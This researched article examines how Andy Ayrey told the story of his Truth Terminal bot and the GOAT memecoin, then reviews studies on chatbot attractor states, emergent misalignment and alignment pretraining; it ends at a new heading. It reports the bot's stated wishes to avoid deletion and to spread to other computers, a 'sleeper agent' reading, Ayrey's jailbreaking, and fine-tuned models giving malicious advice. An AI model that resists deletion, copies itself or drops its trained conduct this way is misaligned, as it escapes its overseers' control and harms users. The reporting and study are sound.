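# Andy Ayrey's interviews and press coverage on Truth Terminal and the Infinite Backrooms, 2024–25

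## Truth Terminal, the GOAT coin and the record of Ayrey's appearances

Andy Ayrey is an artist and web designer who lives in rural New Zealand. In 2024 he made the Infinite Backrooms, a website of automated, open-ended conversations between two AI chatbots. That year he also made Truth Terminal, a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) that he trained on his own chats with one of those chatbots and then gave an account on X. In October 2024 its posts endorsed Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, a memecoin, which is a cryptocurrency based on a joke or trend whose price depends on attention. Buyers drove the coin's total value past $1 billion, and reporters and podcast hosts asked Ayrey to explain it.

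Ayrey uses the word "meme" throughout his interviews, in the broad sense of an idea or joke that people copy from one another, often changing it as they do. Most of what is known about how Truth Terminal was created comes from him, and the published accounts are not always consistent.

### The Infinite Backrooms

After the AI company Anthropic released its Claude Opus model in early 2024, Ayrey began having long conversations with it about consciousness and similar subjects, according to Blake Dodge's 2025 profile in Pirate Wires, an American technology and politics publication. The model's answers grew stranger as the conversations went on. Partly to free up his evenings, Ayrey then automated the process by having two copies of the model talk to each other endlessly. One copy focused on questions of self-awareness, and the other acted as a computer. The Infinite Backrooms website stored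 the transcripts.

Ayrey first posted about the results on 17 March 2024 and opened the site two days later, initially under the name "Dreams of an Electric Mind", according to *Truth Terminal: a reconstruction of events*, an account on the forum LessWrong assembled from archived posts. The account originally stated that Ayrey had fine-tuned Claude on material from the message board 4chan, but a correction on the page says he had only prompted it. Fine-tuning changes a language model by training it further on a small set of chosen text, while a prompt is text that the model reads at the start of a conversation and leaves the model unchanged. The chatbots in the Backrooms were therefore Anthropic's ordinary product given unusual instructions, whereas Truth Terminal was a model that Ayrey had fine-tuned.

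By Ayrey's count, the site produced about 9,000 conversations. He told Dodge that in roughly a third of them the chatbots converged on ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism, and that they would sometimes act out dissolving into a void or try to finish each other's sentences. One conversation instead produced a mock religion based on "goatse", an explicit photograph of a man's anus that circulated on early internet shock sites. In its scripture, the "Goatse Gospels", contemplating the picture brings spiritual insight.

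That was one conversation among thousands, and it mattered because Ayrey picked it out. He found it funny and thought the idea would catch on. He wrote a paper on religions that language models generate, which he called "LLMtheisms", and used the Goatse Gospels as his case study. Another copy of Claude, which had taken no part in the Backrooms, helped him write it.

### How Ayrey made Truth Terminal

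Ayrey gave the fullest account of the training to Dodge. He wanted an AI clone of himself that could carry on the conversation with Claude in his place, so he decided to fine-tune a model on his side of their past exchanges. By his account, he made a mistake in the code that gathered the training examples, and most of the training set ended up being exchanges in which he had said something that made Claude refuse.

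It is easy to see why that would matter. A fine-tuned model picks up whatever its examples have most of. Ayrey had meant to supply a fair sample of his own talk, curious and reflective, and he supplied mainly the provocations. The model that came out wrote like the teenager he had been on the forums of the early 2000s, crude and hungry for attention. He described it to Dodge as a "misaligned thing", a term from the study of alignment, which means getting an AI system to act on the values and intentions that people want it to have. (Upward Spiral, the research lab he went on to found, works on alignment.)

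Ayrey is Dodge's only source for the coding error, though he had told a similar story before. Zarinah Agnew interviewed him for the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, which was online by January 2025. He says the bot was trained on "a sort of corruption" of his chats, but does not mention refusals. He estimates the training data at "maybe 500 megabytes" and says this was all the model needed to absorb his way of seeing the world.

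Other accounts describe different training data. *Truth Terminal: a reconstruction of events* says Ayrey fine-tuned the model on about 500 of the most bizarre Backrooms conversations, plus the paper on AI religions. Ayrey himself gave the paper a central role in a post of 21 October 2024, which IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey* reproduces. He wrote that two AIs produced a "maladaptive meme virus" and that he got it into a language model by writing "a shitpost of a research paper" (a shitpost is a deliberately silly piece of online writing).

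These versions can be partly reconciled if the training set held private chats, Backrooms transcripts and the paper, which would also explain how a clone of Ayrey came to know the Goatse Gospels so well. The figures of 500 conversations and 500 megabytes are harder to reconcile. A megabyte of plain text is about a million characters, so each conversation would have to be as long as a long novel. Either the conversations were a small part of the data or one of the figures is imprecise, and Ayrey's "maybe" suggests that his was an estimate.

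Sources also differ on which model Ayrey started from. Agnew's introduction names Llama 70b, a Meta model that anyone can download and modify, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). The LessWrong account names Llama 3.1, but Meta released that version on 23 July 2024, five weeks after the bot's first post, so Ayrey cannot have started with it, though he may have switched to it later. *Truth Terminal*, an entry in the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme, calls the bot one of Ayrey's "Claude bots", which looks like a confusion with the Backrooms. Agnew's introduction deserves more trust on this point because it accompanies a published interview with Ayrey, who built the bot, but the evidence doesn't identify the model more precisely than a Llama with 70 billion parameters.

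The model wrote commands into a simulated computer terminal, including one that posted messages on X, and Ayrey chose among its outputs.

### From the first post to the coin

The main events, with the sources for their dates:

- **17 June 2024.** The account published its first post, announcing that it was online and "ready to dispense truths" (Know Your Meme).
- **8 July 2024.** Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, reposted an image from Ayrey of what the bot would do with $5 million. After an exchange with the account he offered it $50,000 in bitcoin. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*, an article from a cryptocurrency news site, dates the payment to 9 July.
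- **10 October 2024.** The account posted about an invented species, Goatseus Maximus. About an hour later an X user presented it with a newly created coin of nearly the same name (*Truth Terminal: a reconstruction of events*).
- **11 October 2024.** Ayrey asked the bot in public whether it endorsed the coin. Twelve minutes later it posted that it did. Know Your Meme puts the endorsement on 10 October, which a difference of time zones would explain.
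- **14 and 15 October 2024.** GOAT's market value passed $150 million on the Monday and $225 million on the Tuesday (Protos).
- **18 October 2024.** A Reddit user reported that the GOAT in the bot's wallet was worth more than $1 million (Know Your Meme).

Dodge gives a different chronology in the Pirate Wires profile, in which Ayrey has the idea for the clone "one July morning", opens the X account the same month and is negotiating with Andreessen within a week. But the first post is dated 17 June, so the account had been running for three weeks before Andreessen's offer. Burt Helm wrote in a feature for The Information, a technology news outlet, that Ayrey released the bot on X "last spring", which is just about true of 17 June. The bot also spent some time talking to other chatbots on a Discord chat server before it reached X, and an early version there could explain some of the vagueness.

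Truth Terminal did not post about goatse at first. According to the LessWrong write-up, its posts up to 4 July were general musings and jokes, and it first mentioned the meme on 8 July, a few hours after another user had asked it a question containing the phrase "deep shitposts". The write-up interprets the change as a case of a "sleeper agent", a model that hides a behaviour until a trigger sets it off. The evidence for this interpretation is thin. If the write-up is right about the training data, the theme was already in it. Ayrey also chose which posts reached X, so the absence of goatse there for two and a half weeks is weak evidence of what the model was generating.

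In the exchange over money, the account asked for funds for a new processor, "AI tunings" and "financial security". Its posts also listed plans for a cryptocurrency and a film about the "Goatse Singularity". Ayrey said that neither he nor the bot had created the GOAT coin. Protos reported his statement to correct a persistent misunderstanding, found in a version of the story that went viral in October, that Andreessen had funded an AI which then launched its own coin. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) agree with Ayrey and credit the coin to an anonymous developer in *Truth Terminal*, an episode of their firm's podcast on which Ayrey was not a guest. The developer used Pump.fun, a service on the Solana blockchain that lets anyone issue a memecoin.

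The bot had supplied the name and the story. Dodge describes it vowing to keep writing about Goatseus Maximus until the creature existed, and a coin with that name appeared within about an hour of the post on 10 October. This fits a word Ayrey likes, hyperstition, which means a story that helps to make itself true because people act on it. He uses it as a verb when he tells Agnew about filling future training data with texts that "hyperstition the best version of the future". GOAT came about in an ordinary way. A stranger saw a catchy name on an account that a famous investor had paid, made a coin with that name and showed it to the bot.

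Helm writes that the bot then promoted the coin without prompting from Ayrey. This is hard to reconcile with the question Ayrey publicly asked the bot on 11 October.

The highest market capitalisation in these sources is $1.3 billion, from Dodge's profile, which does not date the peak. Horowitz and Andreessen gave $300 million on 22 October, while Helm has the coin above $500 million within ten days, which is roughly the same time. The price was moving fast, so any single figure for October is a snapshot. Market capitalisation is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins in existence, so it far overstates what holders would get if they all tried to sell at once. Headlines about the first "AI millionaire" call for the same caution, because they valued the coins in the wallet at the price of the day.

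Dodge reports that thousands of imitators followed, many of whom sent coins to the bot's wallet in the hope of a mention. Fartcoin, which took its theme from the bot's posts, reached $2.4 billion in January 2025. A hacker attacked Ayrey and used the access to swindle buyers. Ayrey later built a filter to reduce the bot's dealings with cryptocurrency accounts, and in January 2025 he set up a foundation through which human custodians can sign contracts on the bot's behalf.

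### Interviews and profiles

Ayrey's own words are easiest to check in Agnew's interview and Dodge's profile. Agnew prints questions and answers, edited for length and clarity, and a few garbled phrases suggest a lightly polished transcript. Dodge works selected quotations into her own story, and it is not always clear where Ayrey's account stops and her retelling begins.

The recorded conversations are closer to the events but harder to use, because the written record of them consists of episode notes, which can establish what subjects Ayrey discussed and when, but not what he said about them. The cryptocurrency site blocmates published a video interview, *Truth Terminal Creator Andy Ayrey on GOAT, AI Agents & Meme Coins* (2024), less than three weeks after the endorsement. Its notes describe the interview as explaining "How AI Launched its First Meme Coin" and later list "Who made the GOAT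 Coin?" as a topic. In December the journalist Jeff Wilser had Ayrey on his podcast *AI-Curious*, in an episode that covers the hacking and includes a "cameo appearance" by the bot. Two days earlier, the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk had published a profile by Wilser, *The Truth Terminal* (2024).

The list below is incomplete. Openstream's podcast episode *What Is Truth Terminal?* credits another interview, with the broadcaster Mario Nawfal.

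| Date | Outlet | Format | Length | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2024 | blocmates | Video interview | Not stated | Notes only |
| Late 2024 | The Information | Written feature | Not stated | Opening paragraphs; the rest is for subscribers |
| 10 December 2024 | CoinDesk | Written profile | Not stated | Headline and summary |
| 12 December 2024 | *AI-Curious* (Wilser) | Podcast | 67 minutes | Notes only |
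| By January 2025 | Collective Intelligence Project (Agnew) | Written interview, edited | About 1,500 words | Full text |
| 2025 | Pirate Wires | Written profile with quotations | About 2,300 words | Full text |

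## How Ayrey's telling changed from summer 2024 to spring 2025

Jeff Wilser interviewed Ayrey for his podcast both before and after the GOAT craze. Because the host was the same, the two episodes are the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. The first, from summer 2024, presented a playful experiment called "The Little Guy". The second, AI-Curious' *The World's First "AI Millionaire"* (2024), came out on 12 December and covered wealth, agency, hyperstition and a hack. This comparison is limited to the episodes' subjects because it relies only on episode notes.

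Going by the time stamps in the December notes, Wilser and Ayrey spent about four minutes on the bot's origins and personality, six on the coin, nine on the ethics of an AI with agency and wealth, and ten on hyperstition. They then spent nearly nine minutes on the bot's money and the causes it might support, "from saving forests to creating micro-utopias", and eight on the hack. The bot's cameo and the end of the programme took up the remaining nineteen. The coin itself got less than a tenth of the 67 minutes, but about half the programme dealt with money in some form.

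That is very different from "The Little Guy", but it is weak evidence that Ayrey had changed his view of the project. A host who invites a guest back because his bot has become rich will naturally ask about the money. The emphasis also depends on the outlet. The summary of Wilser's CoinDesk profile that week was about how "decentralized AI can make crypto, build community" and turn stories into reality, which suits readers interested in cryptocurrency. Some of the early phase's innocence may also be hindsight. Burt Helm, who described Ayrey's work before Andreessen as a "quirky passion project" in The Information, was writing after the price had risen and had reason to contrast the two periods.

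Ayrey's writing outside interviews is a better test, and he wrote some of it before the coin and some after.

### The paper of April 2024

The earliest piece is Ayrey's paper on religions that language models generate. *I have galloped into the infinite abyss upon a $GOAT*, an excitable essay from the cryptocurrency research firm Delphi Digital, dates the paper to 20 April 2024 and names Claude 3 Opus as co-author. That date is eleven weeks before Andreessen's first exchange with the bot and nearly six months before the coin.

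*When AIs Play God(se)* has the phrase "emergent heresies" in its subtitle. Dorman (2024), *The First AI Agent Millionaire via GOAT Token*, a newsletter of the investment firm Arca, included a summary by the analyst Topher Macpherson, who read Ayrey as exploring how AI agents could create "memetic religions and social superviruses", with the Goatse Gospels as an example. A supervirus is presumably an idea that spreads so well that people pass it on whether or not it benefits them.

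There was a hopeful side as well. According to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*, an October 2024 article from a cryptocurrency news site, Ayrey explained in the paper that recombining familiar religious and spiritual tropes could open up new areas of thought. (The article credits Truth Terminal as his co-author. This is probably a mix-up with Claude, since the paper came out eight weeks before the bot's first post.)

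So the theory seems to have come before the money. Some caution is needed because Macpherson wrote his summary on 28 October, when GOAT's market value was above $700 million, and anyone looking back from then would tend to notice the passages about contagion. But the paper's date and subject do not depend on his summary, and the choice of a mock religion as a case study suggests that Ayrey was already interested in how ideas spread.

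It is harder to judge how seriously Ayrey meant the paper. He later called it a shitpost, which makes his playfulness in summer 2024 and his theorizing in spring 2025 look like parts of the same project. If he wanted to see whether a ridiculous idea would spread, writing it up as mock scholarship was a sensible way to start.

Nothing in these summaries suggests that he foresaw a coin. When one appeared, he fitted it into his existing theory. In a post that Blockworks quotes, he wrote that the coin interested him to the extent that it gave people another reason to pass a meme on, even if the meme was "crude memetic hellspawn". People normally repeat a joke because they find it funny. Someone who owns a coin based on the joke also profits when more people hear it, so they have a reason to keep repeating it after it stops being funny.

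The paper's early date was also useful to people selling the coin. In another article, Blockworks explained that buyers could justify choosing GOAT over millions of other memecoins because it "was months in the making by AI agents". The Delphi Digital essay is an example of this pitch and presents the Backrooms and the paper as early steps in the coin's history. Ayrey's theory was older than GOAT, but from October GOAT's buyers also thought of it as part of what they were buying.

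### The weeks of the price rise

Ayrey at first publicly distanced himself from the coin. He said that someone else had made it and that he was "not a crypto person at all", and Blockworks reported that he seemed surprised by his experiment's turn towards cryptocurrency. His remark may well be true of his background, but it needs qualifying as a description of the project, because the bot had listed plans for a cryptocurrency in its posts three months earlier, in July, and Ayrey was choosing which of its outputs reached X. The particular coin may still have surprised him.

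On 21 October he posted his fullest written explanation, which IQ.wiki reproduces. He admitted that the project was hard to explain concisely and set it out in four steps:

1. The Backrooms produce a "meme virus", and his paper carries it into a language model.
2. The resulting "misaligned language model" uses humour and charisma to persuade a human to give it an X account and build tools for it.
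3. The audience's reactions put "evolutionary pressure" on the bot's character, so that it develops in whatever direction gets a response.
4. Crypto markets, made up of bots and humans, already amount to a "collective superintelligence", although people do not think of them as AI.

He then addressed the suggestion that the bot should be able to make its own blockchain transactions. He wrote that he felt a "strong pull" towards this but thought it "the least interesting part of what's going on here". The project began with his interest in the "DNA of ideas", by which he meant how language models both produce new ideas and grow out of them.

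By "least interesting", Ayrey meant only the popular picture of an AI agent with a wallet making trades. He wasn't dismissing the whole crypto episode, since his fourth step gives the markets a larger role than anything else in the story. Read this way, the October post follows quite closely from the April paper. Ayrey keeps the virus and the interest in where ideas come from, and adds an audience and a market, which the experiment did not have in April.

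The same day, Ayrey also made a statement about his own coins and the bot's. The longest version is in *Truth Terminal Founder*, a report from the cryptocurrency news service ChainCatcher. He disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT, all of it from other people, and that he had passed some of his coins on to friends and AI researchers. He said he had not traded since the excitement began, because he knew too much about how the bot worked and trading would be unfair. He managed the bot's wallet himself and said he would transfer it to a trust or something similar. He would leave its holdings alone until there was "a transparent governance process".

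At the prices of that week, at which IQ.wiki puts the bot's holdings, including 1.93 million GOAT, at about $832,000, Ayrey's own coins were worth roughly half a million dollars. He did not pretend to be indifferent to this and wrote that he "certainly" hoped to benefit. He also promised not to sell before he had published a roadmap, a research paper on the process and an artist's statement. (The wording in ChainCatcher looks like a translation. It has "statements from artists" where IQ.wiki has "artist statement", so the sense is more reliable than the exact phrases.)

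The disclosure marks a change in Ayrey's circumstances, largely unrelated to his opinions. In April, nobody gained or lost by how he described the project. By late October, a careless sentence could move the price of coins he owned. He knew this, and warned that misunderstandings about how language models work could cause large price swings. His promise not to trade addressed the most obvious conflict of interest, but he still had an incentive to keep the story interesting because he held the coins and hoped to benefit.

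Four days later, in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)*, Lazar (2024), a philosopher who writes about AI, placed the project somewhere between "performance art, gonzo AI alignment research, and a pump-and-dump investment strategy". In a pump-and-dump, promoters talk up an asset and then sell it to the people they have convinced. Ayrey's pledge, as long as he kept it, ruled out selling his own coins this way. Lazar's description also shows that an outside observer already saw alignment research in the project in October 2024.

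The blocmates interview is from the same week. The 46-minute audio version came out on 24 October, five days before the page on the outlet's own site. The listed subjects include who made the coin and the risks and benefits of combining AI with cryptocurrency. The last item on blocmates' own page is "Early ALPHA on Andy's Startup", "alpha" being traders' slang for information that others do not have yet. So Ayrey was already talking about a company two weeks after the endorsement. The notes don't include its name, but it may have been Upward Spiral or a forerunner of it. If so, his move from experiment to organisation began during the price rise, not the following spring.

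The interview with Mario Nawfal adds little. Openstream credits it for material on Truth Terminal's "origins and goals", which suggests that Ayrey was explaining the purpose of the bot as well as the coin.

### The foundation and the bot as a child

By the time he spoke to Agnew, in an interview that was online by January 2025, Ayrey had spent some weeks in what he called the "Eye of Sauron". He told her he had been "a bit close to the edge of sanity at a few points". He still talked about ideas that take hold of people, and was still unimpressed by the talk of AI agents. When people called Truth Terminal an agent, he asked which part they meant, and did not claim to know the answer. It could be the model, which had persuaded him to do things for it, the ideas, which had made strangers create coins, or the bot as it ran, with Ayrey picking among possible continuations of its text.

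What is new in this interview is a note of responsibility for the bot. Truth Terminal talked like a teenage boy, he said, but reasoned like a toddler, and a lot of people were making a lot of money from "what is basically — a baby". In October he had described a character that evolved under pressure from its audience. The same facts now came with a moral attached, because if the bot is a child then the crowd is exploiting it and somebody ought to be looking after it. (Ayrey warned in the same interview against treating language models as though they had souls, so he presumably did not mean the comparison literally.)

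The foundation he set up in early 2025 gave that idea a legal form. In a statement carried by Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, he said it would hold all the intellectual property and wallets connected with the bot, protect the bot from interference and help it achieve its goals. He described the arrangement as temporary, a kind of "guardianship" or "custody", with the ultimate goal of making Truth Terminal "a sovereign, independent entity". Coinlive took the statement from Odaily, a Chinese outlet, so here too the English may be a translation.

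Ayrey also had a financial reason to set up a foundation. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency data site, reports that he did so to deal with the rising paper value of the bot's assets, and that lawyers were looking for a way to assign the assets to the bot without giving him an outsized tax bill. He may also have wanted to protect the bot, but his talk of guardianship does not fully explain the foundation, since anyone holding volatile coins that were not quite his own would have wanted a similar structure.

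The plan itself was not new either. Ayrey had promised a trust in October and said it should be designed to meet the bot's "needs", but he did so in a disclosure meant to protect people who had bought the coin. By January, in his telling, the bot had become the main party in need of protection. Up to this point, the change is one of emphasis.

Of all the changes in Ayrey's account, the goal of sovereignty comes closest to a real change of framing. In October he had resisted the story of a bot that transacts for itself, and now he was proposing that Truth Terminal should eventually answer only to its own expectations. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because an entity can be legally independent without being a trader. But the proposal is hard to reconcile with what he told Agnew. If what people call Truth Terminal includes Ayrey choosing among its outputs, making it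 independent would mean removing him, and the result would be a different system from the one that became famous.

The foundation's first dealings also tested his October promises. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports a private sale of Fartcoin and says Ayrey and a finance committee had discussed how to manage the wallet without disturbing the market. Selling privately helps because it keeps the coins off the public exchange, where a large sale would push the price down. CoinGape, another news site, describes a transaction on 21 January, probably the same one, and says the proceeds were used to buy more GOAT.

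Whether this kept the promise depends on what counts as a transparent governance process. Ayrey had a foundation and a finance committee in place. CryptoRank also mentions a council and a roadmap, one of the three documents he had said he would publish before touching his own coins. A sceptic could reply that the committee's transparency depends on what it publishes. On his personal holdings, he went beyond the October pledge. According to CoinGape, he committed to donating his GOAT once it was practical, but set no date.

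Coinlive reported that GOAT had risen 31% in 24 hours, to about 36 cents, and credited the foundation statement. CoinGape pointed to the pledge, and buying GOAT with the proceeds of another coin would also have helped raise the price. The rise added roughly $100,000 to the paper value of Ayrey's 1.25 million coins. He had said he would give them away, so this is not evidence of bad faith, but it shows how far his explanations of the project had become financial news.

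### Spring 2025

Blake Dodge's profile in Pirate Wires, dated 27 March 2025, has the most developed version of the story. Dodge opens by saying that Ayrey "accidentally spawned an egregiously misaligned artificial intelligence" in an experiment that went wrong. She asks whether knowing how to misalign an AI puts him "a step ahead in figuring out how to align it". By then he had a foundation for the bot and Upward Spiral for the research, and the coin was one episode in a longer story about raising a badly behaved AI well.

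This inference is Dodge's, and it is generous. Someone who has crashed a car has learned something about driving, but not necessarily how to build a safer car. Ayrey had already used the word "misaligned" in his post of 21 October 2024, when the coin was eleven days old, so he did not add the subject of alignment in 2025 to suit a new lab.

The accounts differ on what caused the misalignment. In October he presented it as his own work, writing that two AIs had produced a virus and that he had got it into a model by writing a paper. He told Dodge that a coding error had filled the training data with his provocations, and that the bot's bad character was an accident. Both could be true, since he could have written the paper on purpose and botched the data later. But in the first account he comes across as an artist who released something to see what it would do, and in the second as a researcher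 who made a mistake and learned from it.

The dates don't establish whether Ayrey adjusted the story to fit the lab. He had already given Agnew a vaguer form of the accident story by January, two months before the Pirate Wires profile, but he had been talking about a start-up since October.

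## What Ayrey says the bot shows about AI

Ayrey draws four general lessons from Truth Terminal, and whether they are right doesn't depend on the bot's true history. He thinks stories affect people more than models do, and that chatbots are simulators that normally play a helpful assistant. He also thinks hopeful writing published today will make later models better, and that many AIs tuned to small communities would be safer than a few large ones. The fullest versions of these lessons are in his interview with Agnew and in the Pirate Wires profile. Researchers have run experiments relevant to all four, but none tested Truth Terminal itself.

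### Stories and the people who spread them

Ayrey told Agnew that when a language model takes in a large body of text, the text comes to life and "the stories themselves have agency". He later said, more strongly, "We don't have our memes. Our memes have us", and gave GOAT as his example.

Dodge explains the theory behind this in her profile. If most new ideas are recombinations of old ones, then a language model can produce more of them than anything else can, because it has absorbed a vast stock of old ideas and can mix them in ways no person would try. This is why Ayrey values jailbreaking, which means getting a model to drop the behaviour its maker trained into it. He uses it to look for fields of thought that nobody has had the words for yet, rather than to extract drug recipes as other people do.

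Ayrey's claim that stories have agency fits what happened to GOAT, but it is hard to test. Any joke that spreads can count as a story with agency, and nobody hears about the ones that fail. A testable version would be that the Goatse Gospels in particular made GOAT succeed, and that a different joke from the same account would have done much worse. Fartcoin is a rough test. It came from a far simpler joke of the bot's, and at its peak it was worth nearly twice as much as GOAT. That suggests the famous account and the hope of profit mattered more than the Goatse Gospels. Ayrey could reply that the story that attracted buyers was about an AI getting rich. That may be true, but if the story is always identified after the success, the claim doesn't explain why the coin succeeded.

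### What chatbots talk about when left alone

Conversations between chatbots provide cleaner evidence, because no human audience is picking out the good jokes. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. They represented each reply as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, then subtracted each topic's average so that only differences in manner and approach remained. When a model debated a copy of itself, its conversations ended in a region separate from every other model's.

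When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's region, but by different amounts. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, drew its partners into its habit of commenting on the conversation, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. Habits pass from one model to another, much as Ayrey's memes pass between people, but which habits spread depends a good deal on the models, which his slogan leaves out.

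The same question applies to Ayrey's best-known observation about the Backrooms, that about a third of the 9,000 conversations converged on Hindu, Taoist or Buddhist ideas. The figure is his own, and Dodge does not explain how Ayrey sorted the transcripts. Ayrey had also steered one of the two chatbots towards self-awareness and consciousness, so some drift in that direction is unsurprising.

Anthropic found something similar with much less steering. For the May 2025 system card of Claude Opus 4, which reports tests of the model, researchers connected two copies and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. By 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Buddhist or other Eastern themes, some Sanskrit, and blank space standing for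 silence. The word "consciousness" appeared in every one of 200 transcripts, an average of about 96 times each. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations tend to fall into and stay in, and reported that it had not trained the model for this behavior.

This supports Ayrey's observation, which he had made on an earlier Claude model, but it does not confirm his fraction, which depends too much on how conversations are counted and also on their length. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a page of unofficial notes on later Anthropic tests, gives consciousness as the main topic in only about 35% of Claude Opus 4's conversations with itself. That is compatible with the 90–100% figure because a conversation can touch on consciousness without being mainly about it. Ayrey's conversations had no natural end, but when Anthropic let the copies end theirs, they stopped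 after about seven turns, usually before anything spiritual happened.

Other companies' models show the same drift as Claude. For *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) tested seven models by running 60-message conversations between copies of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba reached the bliss state in the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The drift may be becoming less common in newer Claude models. According to *Section 7*, another page of the same unofficial notes, conversations between copies of Claude Mythos Preview centre most often on uncertainty, and 55% end in coherent loops of talk about the conversation itself.

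Ko and Geiping repeat a possible explanation from the writer Scott Alexander, that each copy returns its partner's positive tendencies slightly intensified, so a small bias grows with every turn. If that is right, the Eastern themes reflect the models' training more than the power of Eastern ideas. Their history also casts some doubt on the claim that stories act by themselves, because they came up in thousands of Backrooms conversations without producing a craze, while the religion that did produce one came up in a single conversation and took off after Ayrey noticed it.

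### The assistant as a role

Ayrey told Agnew that "we've invented world simulators". He said that chatbots write dialogues between a person and a helpful computer assistant because their makers trained them to, and that they could write very different things. He had learned from Truth Terminal how little it took to get a different character.

The best evidence on this comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes and repeats the original experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. The training set was 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security hole. After fine-tuning on it, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would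 do as ruler of the world.

Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model that had learned only from wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. The team then looked for the cause inside the model:

1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of separate features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea or style.
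2. They listed the features that had become more active after the bad training.
3. They turned these features up in the ordinary model and down in the misaligned ones, to see which changed the behaviour.

The strongest was one they called the "toxic persona". In ordinary text it responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made GPT-4o behave badly, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. Their explanation, which is close to Ayrey's, is that a model learns many characters from the text it first trains on, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, along with the rest of their personalities.

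Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the experiment on four openly available models, including a small Llama. After training on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice, between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with less than half a percent after training on good advice. The new character was real, but most answers still weren't misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that misalignment varied from question to question, and they could partly predict which questions would be affected from the model's internal activity before the bad training. That fits the idea that fine-tuning brings out something already in the model.

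It is less clear how much of this applies to Truth Terminal. Emergent misalignment is surprising because the bad behaviour goes beyond the training examples. Truth Terminal, by Ayrey's account, learned from provocative material and became provocative, which is imitation. Its stated wishes to avoid deletion and to get onto other computers, which Dodge mentions, are better candidates for emergent behaviour. But Ayrey's chats with Claude were largely about consciousness and vanishing into the void, so the training data may have included talk of deletion too.

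The amount of data was not small by the standards of these experiments either. Even at 2,000 characters each, 6,000 examples come to about 12 megabytes, roughly a fortieth of the 500 megabytes Ayrey estimated. If anything, he understated how easily a model's character can change. But he went too far in telling Agnew that a "much, much higher level of capability" lies behind the assistant. The experiments brought out worse behaviour and often less coherent answers, but no hidden skill.

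### Hopeful text as training data

If models take their characters from their training text, it makes sense to include better characters in it. Ayrey told Agnew that "the memes we put out into the world today become tomorrow's souls". He wants people to flood future training sets with varied, hopeful writing, and suggested "several trillion really aspirational tokens" (tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes). Upward Spiral has started producing such writing. According to Dodge, its researchers prompt models to write about futures in which, for example, AI doesn't ruin the planet or kill people, and keep the results as training data.

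Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran what they call the first controlled test of the underlying idea. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the material about AI. In one version they removed most of it. In two others they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice and behaved either badly or well. They then gave each model thousands of two-option scenarios and counted how often it chose the misaligned action. Some scenarios matched the added documents, and others were drawn from textbooks and had no matching documents.

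| Training text | Misaligned choices, matching scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

This is good evidence for the core of Ayrey's claim, that the text about AI a model is trained on can change how it behaves when it plays an AI. Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and much of the benefit survived the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When prompted to be helpful and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary one. It also scored two to four percentage points lower on general tests of ability. A group called Hyperstition supplied stories for some of the experiments.

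His plan differs from the experiment in important ways, though. The added documents often showed an AI considering a harmful act and explained why it chose otherwise, which is a much more specific lesson than a description of a pleasant future. Tice and colleagues also put the documents straight into the training set, while Ayrey wants people to publish hopeful text, which would have to get through any filtering the developers do. A developer may not need the public's help anyway, since adding about 500 million tokens in the last 1% of the initial training worked nearly as well as adding ten times as many throughout (15.2% misaligned choices after the assistant training, against 13.2%). Nobody knows whether larger models need a fixed amount of such text or a fixed share. At 1%, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 150 billion, which is enormous but well short of several trillion.

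Gloomy text about AI also did less lasting harm than Ayrey's argument suggests. After the assistant training, the model trained on extra stories of AI misbehaviour did better than the ordinary one, possibly because the later training could correct a fault the model had already learned to recognise. Lopez-Sola and colleagues give a different reason not to blame only the web. They gave a raw Llama model and Meta's assistant version of it a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe and alive. The raw model answered much as people do, while the assistant's answers were markedly bleaker. They tested only one pair of models, and measured stated outlook rather than conduct, but the result suggests that how companies train a model after it has learned from web text also matters.

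The models in the Tice experiment were small, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world. The hopeful documents also gave no protection against emergent misalignment, which bears directly on Truth Terminal. Ayrey told Agnew that models trained on aspirational text would be "inherently more good", but this result suggests that someone could still undo the benefit with a few thousand bad examples.

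### Many small AIs or a few large ones

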